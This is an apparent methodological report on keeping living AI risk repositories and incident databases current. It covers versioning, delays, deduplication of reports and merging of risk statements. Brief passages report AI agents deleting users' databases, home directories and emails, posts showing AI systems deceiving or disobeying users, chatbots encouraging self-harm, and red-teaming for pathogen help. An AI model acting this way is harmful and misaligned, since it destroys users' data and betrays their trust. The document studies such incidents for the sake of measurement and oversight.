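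The Version 4 announcement also gives two totals for the database, more than 1,700 risks near the top and "over 1,600 risks extracted from 65 published frameworks" in a background section further down. The database had 65 frameworks after Version 3, so probably nobody updated the second passage. A team can avoid this error by having its web pages take totals directly from the database.

The increments add up to about 1,870 risks, but Slattery and colleagues count 1,725. Through Version 3 the sums match the totals the team announced, so the gap of about 145 seems to arise in Version 4. Rounding is unlikely to explain all of it. The team may have removed or merged some entries, or changed how it counts them, but it mentions no removals in its announcement. A user comparing Versions 3 and 4 would need a list of records added, removed and merged to know which explanation is right.

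### How long a document takes to get in

One way to measure whether a repository is current is to calculate the delay between a document's publication and its inclusion. The Version 4 announcement, dated December 4, 2025, gives only the year of publication for each of its nine documents, so the delays are ranges:

| Year of publication | Documents | Delay before inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 | 0 to 11 months |
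| 2024 | 4 | 11 to 23 months |
| 2023 | 1 | 25 to 35 months |

The 2023 document is a UK government paper written to inform discussions at the AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2 of that year, so it must have taken at least 25 months to enter the repository. The median of the nine delays is the shortest delay among the 2024 documents, which is between 11 and 23 months.

Version 2 did better by this measure. Seven of its 13 documents dated from 2024, and the team released it at the end of that year, so the median delay was under 12 months. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, but there is no sign that the repository is getting faster.

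The same dates show that some of the documents added in updates fill old gaps. Six of the Version 2 documents came out before 2024, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Counting the UK government paper, at least seven of the 22 documents added in Versions 2 and 4 already existed when the team ran its original search. Anyone using the repository's growth to measure new thinking about AI risk would count these older documents as new.

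Delay is a seriously flawed measure of how current a repository is, because it covers only the documents that the team eventually finds. A team that never found any old documents would have a short median delay and look up to date. De Silva and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the reviews against an independent list. A repository team could do something similar with the bibliography of a recent survey of AI risks, by counting how many of the entries that meet its inclusion rules are already in the repository.

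It would also help to record when the team found each document, decided to include it and released it. A long wait before the team finds a document suggests that the search is weak. Delays after that suggest that too few people are available to extract and code the risks. Releasing documents in batches also adds to the delay. A framework recommended just after Version 3 came out had to wait about eight months for Version 4, however quickly the team assessed it.

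Automated monitoring could help repositories find new studies sooner. *AI for policy*, by ESN-CA, a Canadian network of evidence-synthesis teams, describes a planned system that would take in new empirical studies every day from OpenAlex, an open index of research publications. The system would sort the studies by policy sector, then by a taxonomy for that sector, and feed them into evidence maps that reviewers keep up to date. The Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative is designing the system, and ESN-CA is preparing to use it.

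A daily feed could replace an AI risk repository's occasional searches of academic databases, but it would leave two problems. A feed of empirical studies would miss many frameworks, which propose categories without testing anything, and it could miss company and government reports, as academic databases do. Faster discovery also wouldn't help a team with too few people to read the results. If a feed delivered 20 records a day and the team could screen 50 a week, the backlog would grow by 90 records a week.

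### Version numbers, change logs and identifiers

PRISMA-LSR adds four items to the standard checklist for systematic reviews. Akl and colleagues ask authors to report the schedule for each step and any plan for ending updates (item L1), changes to the methods (L2), changes to the results (L3), and who did what in each version (L4). They also ask for a version number in the title. They wrote the checklist mainly for reviews of health treatments, but a repository can use most of it unchanged.

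Version numbers matter because people build on a particular state of the database. If a regulator cites "the MIT AI Risk Repository" without a version, a reader a year later can't tell which version the regulator used. The team should keep every old version available for download and never alter it, even to fix a mistake. Corrections should go in the next version, with an entry in the change log.

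A useful log has one line for each change, with the date, the record, the old and new content, the reason and the person responsible. It should cover decisions as well as records. The MIT team keeps a public list of the documents it has included and excluded, so someone who recommended a framework can check whether it was included. This transparency matters more because, since Version 2, only one person has extracted and coded the risks from each new document.

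The MIT Domain Taxonomy had 23 subdomains in December 2024 and has 24 now. When a team adds a subdomain, it has to check the old records for any that belong there. Otherwise the new subdomain will look rarer than it is, because only documents added after the change will count toward it. Authors who follow PRISMA-LSR should report whether they applied a new method to the studies they had already included. Akl and colleagues looked for a published review that had done this and found none.

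Announcing such changes before making them is good practice. When readers asked the e-cigarette team to cover long-term use of e-cigarettes, the team published its plan to cover this outcome before adding it in an update. Siafis and colleagues stated at the outset that their first version would use narrow inclusion rules and later versions would use broader ones. An AI risk team could likewise start with general frameworks and list the specialised ones it plans to add later.

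Identifiers let other people's tools keep working after these changes. In the AI Incident Database, a link to incident 1697 still works if the editors rewrite the incident's title. Problems can arise when a number also marks a position in a list, as in the MIT taxonomy. In Slattery and colleagues' paper, subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 covers fraud and scams. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's database page swaps the two numbers. A company that stored only the numbers could therefore file its anti-fraud controls under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

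To prevent this, a team can assign each category and record a permanent code that doesn't depend on its place in the list, and never reuse it. When the team removes a record, its code should lead to a short note with the reason and a pointer to any replacement.

### Corrections and retractions

Sources change after a team has copied from them. Akl and colleagues quote a living review of drugs to prevent COVID-19 that had included a trial with large positive results for ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The trial was later retracted, and the review's authors removed it from the next version. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a living meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, lists the ability to respond to corrections and retractions among the advantages of the living format.

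A repository team has to handle a retraction or correction differently depending on what the record claims. If a journal retracts a framework, its authors still proposed the risks in it, so the team can keep the records and mark the source as withdrawn. If the retracted paper was the only evidence that a mitigation works, the team should withdraw that claim and notify users who may have relied on it. For an incident, a newspaper's correction may change the account of who was responsible or whether an AI system was involved. In each case, marking the record is better than silently deleting it, because people who have copied the data need to learn what happened.

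A search for new documents won't find these changes, so the team also has to recheck old sources. Preprints, about a third of the MIT repository's documents, need the most attention because their authors can revise them at any time. A journal version may add, drop or rename risks. The team should record which version of a preprint it used and check once a year for a newer one.

### Saying when updates have stopped

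De Silva and colleagues use "zombie" for reviews that are living in name only. In June 2023, 20 of the 25 COVID-19 reviews were still labelled living, and seven of those 20 had gone more than a year without a new version. Some authors had privately decided that no more updates were needed, but the Cochrane Library gave them no simple way to tell readers. Cochrane had proposed the labels "up to date", "update pending" and "no update planned" in 2016 but never introduced them.

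PRISMA-LSR recommends a dated status notice between versions. The notice should state whether the review is continuing, when the team last searched, which eligible studies are waiting to be added, and when to expect the next version. For the MIT repository, it could begin: "Version 4, December 4, 2025. Last database search: April 4, 2024. Later additions came from recommendations." Policymakers would learn more about how current the data are from this notice than from the word "living".

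Akl and colleagues list four possible reasons to retire a living review: the evidence has become conclusive, the question no longer matters to users, no new studies are likely, or the resources have run out. A review on delayed antibiotic prescriptions stopped for the first reason in August 2022, after five years, because the evidence was judged reasonably certain. AI risk repositories are unlikely to reach that point soon, and new frameworks keep appearing, so they are much more likely to stop because they run out of money.

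Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the MIT repository depends on continued institutional support, and they promise to state on the website if it becomes a static archive. But a team that loses its funding may have nobody left to post the notice, so an automatic notice would be safer. The website could display the date of the last search and change its label from "living" to "archive" after, say, 12 months without a new search, unless a team member confirms that work is continuing.

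## Merging several reports of the same incident

Every update brings in material that a repository may already hold in another form. This problem is mostly solved for documents. Scopus and a preprint server may both return the same paper, so reviewers remove the extra copies before screening. They first match records by DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for one publication that most journal articles have. Two records with the same DOI are almost certainly the same document. If a DOI is missing, reviewers compare the title, authors and year, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and check near matches by hand.

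A preprint and its journal article usually have different DOIs and may also differ in year or title. A repository should count them as one framework but keep a link to both.

Cleaned web addresses identify news articles much as DOIs identify papers. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to remove the tracking codes that websites add to addresses, because these can make one article appear under several addresses. But a matching address only shows that two people submitted the same article. Two newspapers that cover the same crash publish under different addresses, headlines and authors, and often on different dates, so none of the usual fields match.

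### Why incidents are harder

Reports of one incident can arrive years apart. McGregor expected this when introducing the AI Incident Database, because people often write and submit reports long after the incident's record is created. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how coverage moves from first reports to analysis and then to stories about trends. An incident that leads to a court case may get new coverage at every hearing.

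The reports also disagree. An early article may give the wrong number of victims or leave out the company that made the system. Better journalism can't always settle these disagreements. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that device logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and that even a developer may not know how a customer had set up the system. The detail needed to tell whether two reports match may no longer exist.

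Some articles discuss a pattern across several incidents. A feature on chatbots and teenagers might mention five earlier cases and quote a psychologist on what they have in common. It doesn't report a sixth incident, and it isn't a duplicate report of any of the five. Software that compares wording can easily misclassify the feature because it shares vocabulary with reports of all five.

### Deciding what counts as one incident

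Two people can't agree on whether reports match until they agree on where an incident begins and ends. Atherton and McGregor give the database's editors these defaults:

| What the new source describes | What editors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A later stage of a known event | add the report to the existing incident | a regulator investigates a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance |
| A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm | consider recording a "variant" of the known incident | a translation tool makes the same offensive mistake for another user |
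| A separate event that shares, say, an actor or a campaign | create a new incident and link the two | one group runs two different voice-cloning scams |
| A pattern with no identifiable event | record an "issue", the database's term for a hazard | a study of bias across many hiring tools |
| Something unclear | keep the report and ask for editorial review | two crash reports with no location |

Lawsuits, recalls and apologies usually belong in the record of the original event. Otherwise, the incident count would depend partly on how often victims sue.

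The defaults still leave hard cases. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the decisions, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database records the whole scandal as one incident, but an editor could reasonably have recorded one for each family harmed. A single record suits a reader who wants to learn what went wrong, but it would badly mislead someone comparing incidents, because the scandal would count the same as a single offensive translation.

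Editors sometimes can't separate events because the sources group them. Investigators and journalists have grouped Tesla crashes without giving the technical details needed to tell them apart. The database therefore has an incident for a US regulator's investigation, after more than a dozen fatal accidents, into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

Disinformation campaigns raise the opposite problem, because both the campaign and its parts may deserve a record. The database has incidents for broad Russian campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because the deepfake had enough coverage of its own. The current guide allows both kinds of record when each would help someone searching, and one report may support both. It also warns against creating a record for every post or image. This is sensible for an archive, but anyone who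 adds up the records will count some harms twice.

### Pairs, groups and two kinds of error

Once a team has defined what counts as an incident, it can look for pairs of reports that might match, judge each pair, group the reports that match, and check the results by hand. It needs to shortlist pairs first because *n* reports form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 400,065 pairs for 895 reports and about 35 billion for 264,776 reports.

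People can do all of this by hand in a small collection. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop, McGregor (2026) says humans reviewed the database's first 6,173 reports. The largest automated collection discussed below has 43 times as many.

To see how grouping errors affect a count, suppose a database receives ten reports of four incidents. Five reports cover a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, three cover another obstruction by the same company a month later, and the other two incidents have one report each. The group of five contains ten pairs and the group of three contains three pairs, so 13 of the 45 possible pairs are true matches.

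Pairwise precision and recall apply the measures used for screening to pairs of reports. Precision is the share of merged pairs that describe the same incident, and recall is the share of all pairs describing the same incident that were merged.

| What the software does | Group sizes | Pairs placed together | True pairs among them | Precision | Recall | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
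| Groups everything correctly | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 13 | 13 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Splits the five reports | 3, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 54% | 5 |
| Merges the two obstructions | 8, 1, 1 | 28 | 13 | 46% | 100% | 3 |
| Merges the two single reports | 5, 3, 2 | 14 | 13 | 93% | 100% | 3 |
| Splits the five and merges the two single reports | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 54% | 4 |

The split could easily happen if three of the five articles appeared on the day of the incident and two covered the regulator's notice months later. Precision stays perfect and recall nearly halves, but the incident count is only one too high. Merging the two obstructions would make the count one too low.

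Large groups dominate these percentages because they contain so many pairs. Merging the two single reports loses an incident, just as merging the obstructions does, but precision falls only to 93%. A database could therefore lose many little-reported incidents and still score highly. In the last row, two mistakes cancel out and give the right count from the wrong groups, so checking the total alone would miss them.

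### Three pipelines compared

Three papers from 2026 describe automated methods for merging reports, each for a different kind of material. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups news reports, mostly in Chinese and English, into a dataset of the same name. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) groups posts on the social network X in which users shared evidence of AI systems disobeying or deceiving people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pools the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor to compare the incidents with companies' financial filings.

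| | RiskNet | Posts on X | Three pooled databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 264,776 news reports | 895 posts | records of incidents, many already grouped by editors or software |
| Candidates | up to 300 similar reports for each report | every pair of posts, then groups with the same product and action | records with similar wording, dated within 45 days |
| Judgement | trained classifier | similarity thresholds | language model |
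| Grouping rule | every report must match every other | average similarity, then chains of merges | language model divides each cluster |
| Further check | test against known incidents | review of groups with three or more posts | repeat judgements on pairs |
| Incidents | 54,386 | 698 | 9,001 |

#### Finding candidates

Zhang and colleagues first used a language model to discard general discussion of AI risk, keeping only reports that identified an actor, a type of incident and an AI system, plus a time or a place. This removes many of the features and opinion pieces that cause problems later, but in a test on 2,000 articles, the screening step recognised only 76% of the reports that people had classified as describing a specific event. A widely covered incident would still be included after losing a quarter of its reports, but an incident with only one report might be missed.

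For each remaining report, the software ran two searches. One compared the full text, and the other compared a short summary of the actors, system, cause and outcome, so that background material wouldn't hide a match. The software kept only the 150 closest reports from each search, which reduced the number of comparisons from 35 billion to at most 79 million.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had only 895 posts, few enough to compare them all. They scored the similarity of the posts' summaries from 0 to 1, based on shared words and two-word phrases, and grouped posts with an average similarity of at least 0.45. This produced 809 groups. Because people describe the same event in very different words, the team then looked for groups that mentioned the same product and type of action, such as "Claude" and deleting data. It merged two groups if their posts were made within 60 days of each other and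 had an average similarity of at least 0.15. These 119 merges left 690 groups.

Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an article's web address or an AI Incident Database number. They then clustered records with similar wording and dates. But a shared address doesn't prove that two records describe the same incident, because the AI Incident Database lets one article support separate records for a campaign and for one of its parts.

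The 45-day limit also fits poorly with the team's own definition, which treats later lawsuits and fines as part of the original incident. A record of a lawsuit filed six months later would fall outside the initial cluster and stay separate unless a later comparison linked the two. Time limits work better when applied to the date of the event than to the date of the coverage. The AI Incident Database prefers the event date, but a collection of news stories may have only publication dates.

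#### Judging pairs and forming groups

RiskNet's classifier estimates whether two reports describe the same incident. It checks whether they agree on details such as the type and severity of harm, and how similar their accounts of the actors, causes and results are. Zhang and colleagues trained it on more than 2,000 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. For the negative examples, they chose reports that looked alike but belonged to different incidents. These are much better training than random pairs, which are usually easy to tell apart.

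Combining matched pairs of reports into groups can do more damage than the pairwise judgements themselves. If report A matches B and B matches C, the software may group all three without comparing A with C. A few false matches can then join long chains of unrelated incidents. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, they got one group of more than 260,000 reports. They switched to complete linkage, which adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. The largest group in the finished dataset has 151 reports.

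Complete linkage has the opposite weakness, because one missed match can split an incident. The classifier finds 82% of true pairs. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of finding all ten pairs among five reports would be 0.82^10, or about 14%. Mistakes tend to cluster in reports that are hard to match, so the true chance is probably higher, but incidents with many reports are still the most likely to be split.

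Shaffer Shane and colleagues did allow chains, and had to undo some of the results. Six posts from December 2025 to March 2026 ended up in one group because each involved Claude deleting data, but they described six different users' losses, including a database, a set of bookmarks and a Downloads folder. The 60-day limit didn't prevent this because it applied to each merge, not to the finished group.

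Allmendinger and colleagues gave each cluster to a language model and asked it to divide the records into incidents. A model can use details that a similarity score ignores, such as different towns in otherwise identical stories. If human editors at the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC had kept records apart, the model could merge them only in a separate comparison of each pair. If it judged that a pair described the same incident, the team ran the comparison twice more without showing it the earlier answer, and took the majority verdict.

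These repeat runs reduce false merges but can't recover missed merges, because the team did not recheck pairs the model labeled as different.

#### What is known about accuracy

Only Zhang and colleagues report a test of their groups against known incidents. Pairwise precision was 51%, so about half of the matches that the classifier proposed were wrong, but the finished groups scored 0.895 out of 1. That score is the average overlap between the reports in each true incident and those in the software's group paired with it. The strict grouping rule probably explains most of the difference, since a false match between two reports has no effect unless the rest of the group matches too.

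The classifier's 96.3% accuracy means little because a program that answered "different" every time would have scored about 96.2%. The weighted F1 score in screening means little for the same reason.

The software produced 476 groups from 351 actual incidents, an overcount of 36%. If it overcounted the full dataset by the same ratio, the true number of incidents would be about 40,000 rather than 54,386. This is only a rough estimate, because the test used incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, while about two thirds of the reports in RiskNet come from Chinese news collections. The error could be larger or smaller for those reports.

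Shaffer Shane and colleagues relied on reviewing groups with three or more posts. They call the review manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for that step, so a language model apparently did at least some of it. The review corrected errors, including the six deletions, and raised the total from 690 to 698 incidents. It also seems to have introduced an error. The team split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, but its notes describe one post as a later report of a database deletion already in the group, and another as a follow-up to a codebase wipe already in the group. The fifth post is a round-up of failures by several products. Merging the two duplicates would lower the total to 696, and also removing the round-up would lower it to 695.

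The team treated the 93-day span of the Replit posts as evidence that they had been wrongly chained together. But it kept 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory in one group, even though they spanned 90 days. A long span is a good reason to recheck a group, but it isn't enough to determine whether the posts describe the same incident.

These errors affect the count much less than a single viral story can. Merging removed 197 posts, 111 of which were repeat reports of one incident, in which the AI agent OpenClaw deleted the emails of a user named Summer Yue. Without merging, that incident would have made up an eighth of the total.

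Allmendinger and colleagues checked their models' labels against a human coder's, but those checks don't measure how accurately reports were grouped by incident. Because 6,129 of their 9,001 incidents come from the OECD monitor alone, the total depends heavily on how well the software recognised repeated coverage in the monitor's data.

### When in doubt, merge or keep apart

Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their model to keep records separate in uncertain cases, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident." This is the right rule for an archive, since a duplicate record of a crash wastes only a few minutes of a reader's time, but a reader may never find a crash that someone has wrongly merged into another.

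Wrong merges can also be hard to reverse. The AI Incident Database keeps shared records of companies, people and systems, and merging two of these records rewrites every incident that refers to them. Atherton and McGregor warn that editors can't undo this through the ordinary interface. A safer design keeps every original record and stores the grouping separately, so that editors can change the grouping without altering the records.

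The case for keeping doubtful records apart is weaker when the purpose is counting. An event with 50 articles is far more likely to leave a duplicate than an event with one, so keeping them apart inflates the totals for famous companies and well-covered countries. It can also create a false trend if coverage per incident rises over time. In a study like that of Allmendinger and colleagues, an incident that appears twice counts twice in any percentage.

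Merging doubtful cases is better for someone who needs a minimum count. A regulator who wants to say that there were at least 500 separate incidents should merge every pair that might match, so that critics can't reduce the number by finding duplicates. Merging is also better for alerts, because an official who receives eight reports in one alert can notice if they cover two events. Eight separate alerts about one event waste time and may make it look like a wave of failures.

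Most repositories serve both kinds of user, so the best solution is to record the uncertainty. Editors can mark a pair as a possible duplicate and publish two counts, one with the pair merged and one with it separate. In the robotaxi example, if they couldn't tell whether the five reports and the three reports described the same obstruction, they would publish counts of three and four incidents.

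### Why counts still mislead after merging

The OECD monitor can list one incident several times. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it processes news in a rolling four-day window, so related articles that appear more than four days apart may become separate events, and coverage often continues for months. The monitor also picks up stories about patterns and possible vulnerabilities. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it listed 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database listed 1,460, although the two probably draw on many of the same sources.

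They show how large the effect can be by asking in how many conversations with US users a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. A filtered download from the monitor contained eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Four cases are too few to show a trend in either direction.

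Removing duplicates doesn't help when entries differ in size. For the same question, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. It had 12 for 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries, one about a statement by OpenAI on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other about an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of harms at least 5,000-fold, but both increases mostly reflect what a company and some researchers chose to publish that year, not how much more harm occurred.

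A repository can limit this problem by estimating a range for the number of harms each entry covers and marking entries that describe a pattern. Users could then count individual events separately from patterns. An entry without a usable estimate should be marked "unknown", because a blank field will probably be counted as one harm.

Even in a perfect list of equal-sized incidents, the count would depend on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbot conversations about self-harm grew faster than harmful replies did, so the number of harmful replies could rise even as the risk per conversation fell.

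Reporting can change for reasons unrelated to AI. At the time of the paper, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, an average of 40 each. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some run keyword searches or use translation tools to cover other languages. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped, or one started searching the Portuguese-language press, the annual count could change noticeably even if the number of people harmed did not.

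## Grouping risks and mitigations that authors word differently

A shared date or place often shows that two reports describe the same incident, but risks and mitigations have no date or place to compare. To decide whether two records describe the same risk, someone has to work out what each author meant, sometimes from a single phrase.

Grouping risks by their wording can lead to two mistakes, which Slattery and colleagues call the jingle-jangle fallacies, a term they borrow from psychology. The first is to assume that a shared word means a shared risk. "Privacy", for example, can refer to data leaks or government surveillance. A developer can reduce leaks by removing personal data before training, but that won't stop a government from using the finished model to track its critics. The second mistake is to assume that different words mean different risks. "Training-data leakage" and "disclosure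 of memorised personal information" could easily be two names for one problem.

### The same problem with "red teaming"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. That definition would cover work as different as biologists spending two weeks trying to get a model's help with a pathogen and a contractor sending it thousands of automated prompts and counting the offensive replies. According to the report, the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can affect the outcome.

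*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, traces the differences to the planning stage. Practitioners' goals for red teaming shape the test data they write, and the data shape what they count as a successful attack. Only three participants had developed techniques for multi-turn conversations, which they considered closer to real use.

Saeri and colleagues found that the frameworks in their mitigation database use each of the terms "red teaming" and "risk management" for different actions, taken by different people, that reduce risk in different ways. All 13 frameworks refer to risk management, which accounts for 125 of the 831 mitigations, but they define it more or less broadly. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice.

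One mitigation can also have several names. If outsiders attack a model before its release, one author might call it red teaming and another a third-party audit. *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists both as examples of testing and auditing but has a separate subcategory for giving outsiders access to a system. A proposal for "external red teaming" and one for "access for independent safety researchers" could therefore end up in different categories even if their authors had the same exercise in mind.

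Confusing different measures that share a name matters most when someone looks for evidence that a measure works. If a repository has one record called "red teaming", a good result from two weeks of testing by biologists will seem to show that a contractor's automated prompts work too. A maintainer can prevent this by recording who carries out each measure, what they do and how it is supposed to reduce risk.

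### What the figure of 1,725 counts

Slattery and colleagues define the MIT AI Risk Repository's 1,725 entries as the risk categories and sub-categories that the included documents present. The team did not merge equivalent entries, so the figure counts statements about risk, and the description of the entries as "distinct risks" in one passage is inaccurate.

Judging by the repository's own statistics, its entries seem to overlap a lot. The frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains in the Domain Taxonomy. Two of the 74 documents contributed no entries, so an average subdomain draws on about 24 of the other 72. The average subdomain contains about 63 of the 1,506 entries the team could classify. The subdomains are broad, so some of those 63 entries will describe different risks, but it would be surprising if 24 groups of authors writing about the same subject rarely repeated one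 another.

Nobody has published a count of the different risks, and no single count would be correct, because the number depends on how similar two risks must be to count as one. Treating each subdomain as a risk gives 24, while a count that separates leaks of medical records from leaks of home addresses could reach many hundreds. The same is true of the 831 mitigations, which Saeri and colleagues also call "distinct". Users can safely cite the risk figure as "1,725 risk statements from 74 documents".

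### Merging, sorting and linking

A maintainer can merge overlapping statements, sort them into a taxonomy, or keep them all and link each one to a shared entry. The table applies each method to four statements. The first two are examples that Slattery and colleagues give from their database, and the other two are invented. For linking, the shared entry is "an AI system leaks sensitive information".

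| Statement | Merging | Sorting (MIT subdomain) | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Privacy risks" | no clear match | 2.1, compromise of privacy | related |
| "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" | record A | 2.1 | same |
| A chatbot repeats a patient's address from its training data | record A | 2.1 | narrower |
| Police use face recognition to follow protesters | record B | 4.1, disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | related |

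Merging gives the shortest list but loses the most detail. If the merged record keeps only the general wording, a hospital can no longer see that one author was worried about patients' addresses, or that the leak came from training data. A record that says only "privacy risks" is hard to merge correctly, because its author may have meant leaks, surveillance or both. As with incidents, the team can't undo a wrong merge unless it has kept the original records.

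Sorting the four statements into the taxonomy keeps their wording but doesn't remove duplicates or show that the second and third overlap. Subdomain 2.1 also covers systems that correctly infer private facts, such as a pregnancy from someone's shopping, which is a different risk from a leak. Putting "Privacy risks" there implies that its author wasn't thinking of surveillance.

Linking preserves all of this information but leaves no simple total, because a reader who merges only the "same" links gets a higher count than one who also merges the narrower statements. Teams also need a "broader" label for statements such as "Privacy risks", which is broader than the shared entry. With only "same", "narrower" and "related", they would have to choose "related", the vaguest of the three.

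Linking also takes the most work, because the 1,725 statements form nearly 1.5 million pairs. If the team first sorted the statements into 24 subdomains of 63 each and compared only those in the same subdomain, about 47,000 pairs would remain. Software could then shortlist the most likely matches. But by comparing only within subdomains, the team would miss matches between statements in different ones.

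*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) shows that merging is possible on a large scale. It reduced 37,401 mentions of risk to 2,863 risks. The mentions came from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Software treated two mentions as duplicates if both their wording and their meaning were similar enough, and kept the longer one. This was only partly effective, so one author went through each category by hand and a second checked the deletions.

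The MIT count is unlikely to shrink as much. Of the risk sections in model cards, 96% were exact copies of others, so much of the reduction came from removing copied text. Framework authors usually write their own risk descriptions. Keeping the longer of two mentions also has a drawback, because the longer one may describe a narrower risk. Rao and colleagues partly avoided this in the manual stage by keeping risks specific to a particular model or dataset.

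Risk Atlas Nexus already integrates several risk taxonomies, including MIT's, according to *LITMUS* (2026), which presents a system for assigning risks to uses of AI. Connecting a few dozen categories across taxonomies is much less work than connecting 1,725 statements, but it can't show whether two statements in the same category mean the same thing.

For most repositories, the best plan is to keep every statement, sort them all, and then add links within the subdomains that people use most. The team can produce a merged list from the "same" links whenever someone needs one.

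### Best-fit framework synthesis

The MIT team chose to sort the records using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick an existing taxonomy and code the records with it. They then look for themes among the records that don't fit, and add or change categories to accommodate them. They repeat these steps until the categories fit all the relevant records.

Slattery and colleagues based the Domain Taxonomy on a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. Records that did not fit most often concerned the failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or other failures of governance. The team added subdomains for these and a seventh domain for system safety, failures and limitations.

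The Causal Taxonomy grew out of Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of how AI could become dangerous. That classification sorted the dangers by timing, before or after deployment, and by cause, such as a person's deliberate act or a mistake. Over three rounds of revision, the team split these two categories into the current three codes for cause, intent and timing.

Starting from an existing taxonomy saves time but influences the result. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the first taxonomy acts as a "lens". Six of the seven MIT domains still closely follow the areas of a taxonomy designed for language models, although the repository covers all kinds of AI. The seventh includes risks as different as unreliable software and the welfare of AI systems, probably because neither fit the original taxonomy.

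The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) with the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) with the Domain Taxonomy. Some of the others were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

These coverage percentages were bound to be high, because the team kept revising the categories until they fit. The Causal Taxonomy also has an "Other" option for each question. The team chose it for the cause of 21% of the coded risks, either because the source was unclear or because the risk came from people and AI together. It attributed only about 68% of all entries specifically to a human or to an AI system. A better test would be to code new frameworks without changing the categories.

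Saeri and colleagues built the mitigation taxonomy similarly but did not start from any one of the 13 frameworks. After three rounds, they could classify 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%). The remaining 16 included "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into a specific action.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

High coverage means that coders found a category for most records, but another coder might have chosen different categories. Two people have to code the same records independently to find out whether their choices agree.

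Suppose two coders read 100 records and decide whether each describes a risk that arises after deployment. Both say yes to 85 and both say no to 5. They disagree about the other 10, and each coder says yes to 5 of those. Their agreement is 90%.

But each coder said yes to 90 of the 100 records. Two people who said yes that often at random, without reading anything, would both say yes to 81% of the records (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond it:

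κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the coders had both said yes to 45 records and no to another 45, with the same 10 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. By a common convention, kappa above 0.6 is substantial agreement and above 0.8 is almost perfect.

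Before the MIT team screened documents for the risk repository, its two screeners tested themselves on 23 random search results and agreed on 21 of them, or 91%. Hardly any of the search results were relevant, so the screeners probably agreed by rejecting all 21. In that case kappa would have been about zero despite the high agreement. With so few relevant documents in the sample, the test couldn't show whether the screeners would recognise one, so a kappa near zero wouldn't mean they were bad at screening.

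Two coders can have a high kappa and both be wrong if they share a misunderstanding. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, so a value from one set of records may not hold for another.

### How teams have checked their coding

The projects that use these taxonomies differ widely in how they checked the labels. For comparison, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), a project outside the MIT group, used a language model and its own ten risk categories to label what UK listed companies write about AI in their annual reports.

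| Project | Who assigned the labels | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT risks (Slattery and colleagues) | one of three authors for each risk | team discussion where needed | no agreement figure |
| MIT mitigations (Saeri and colleagues) | authors, with suggestions from language models | cross-checks among authors | no agreement figure |
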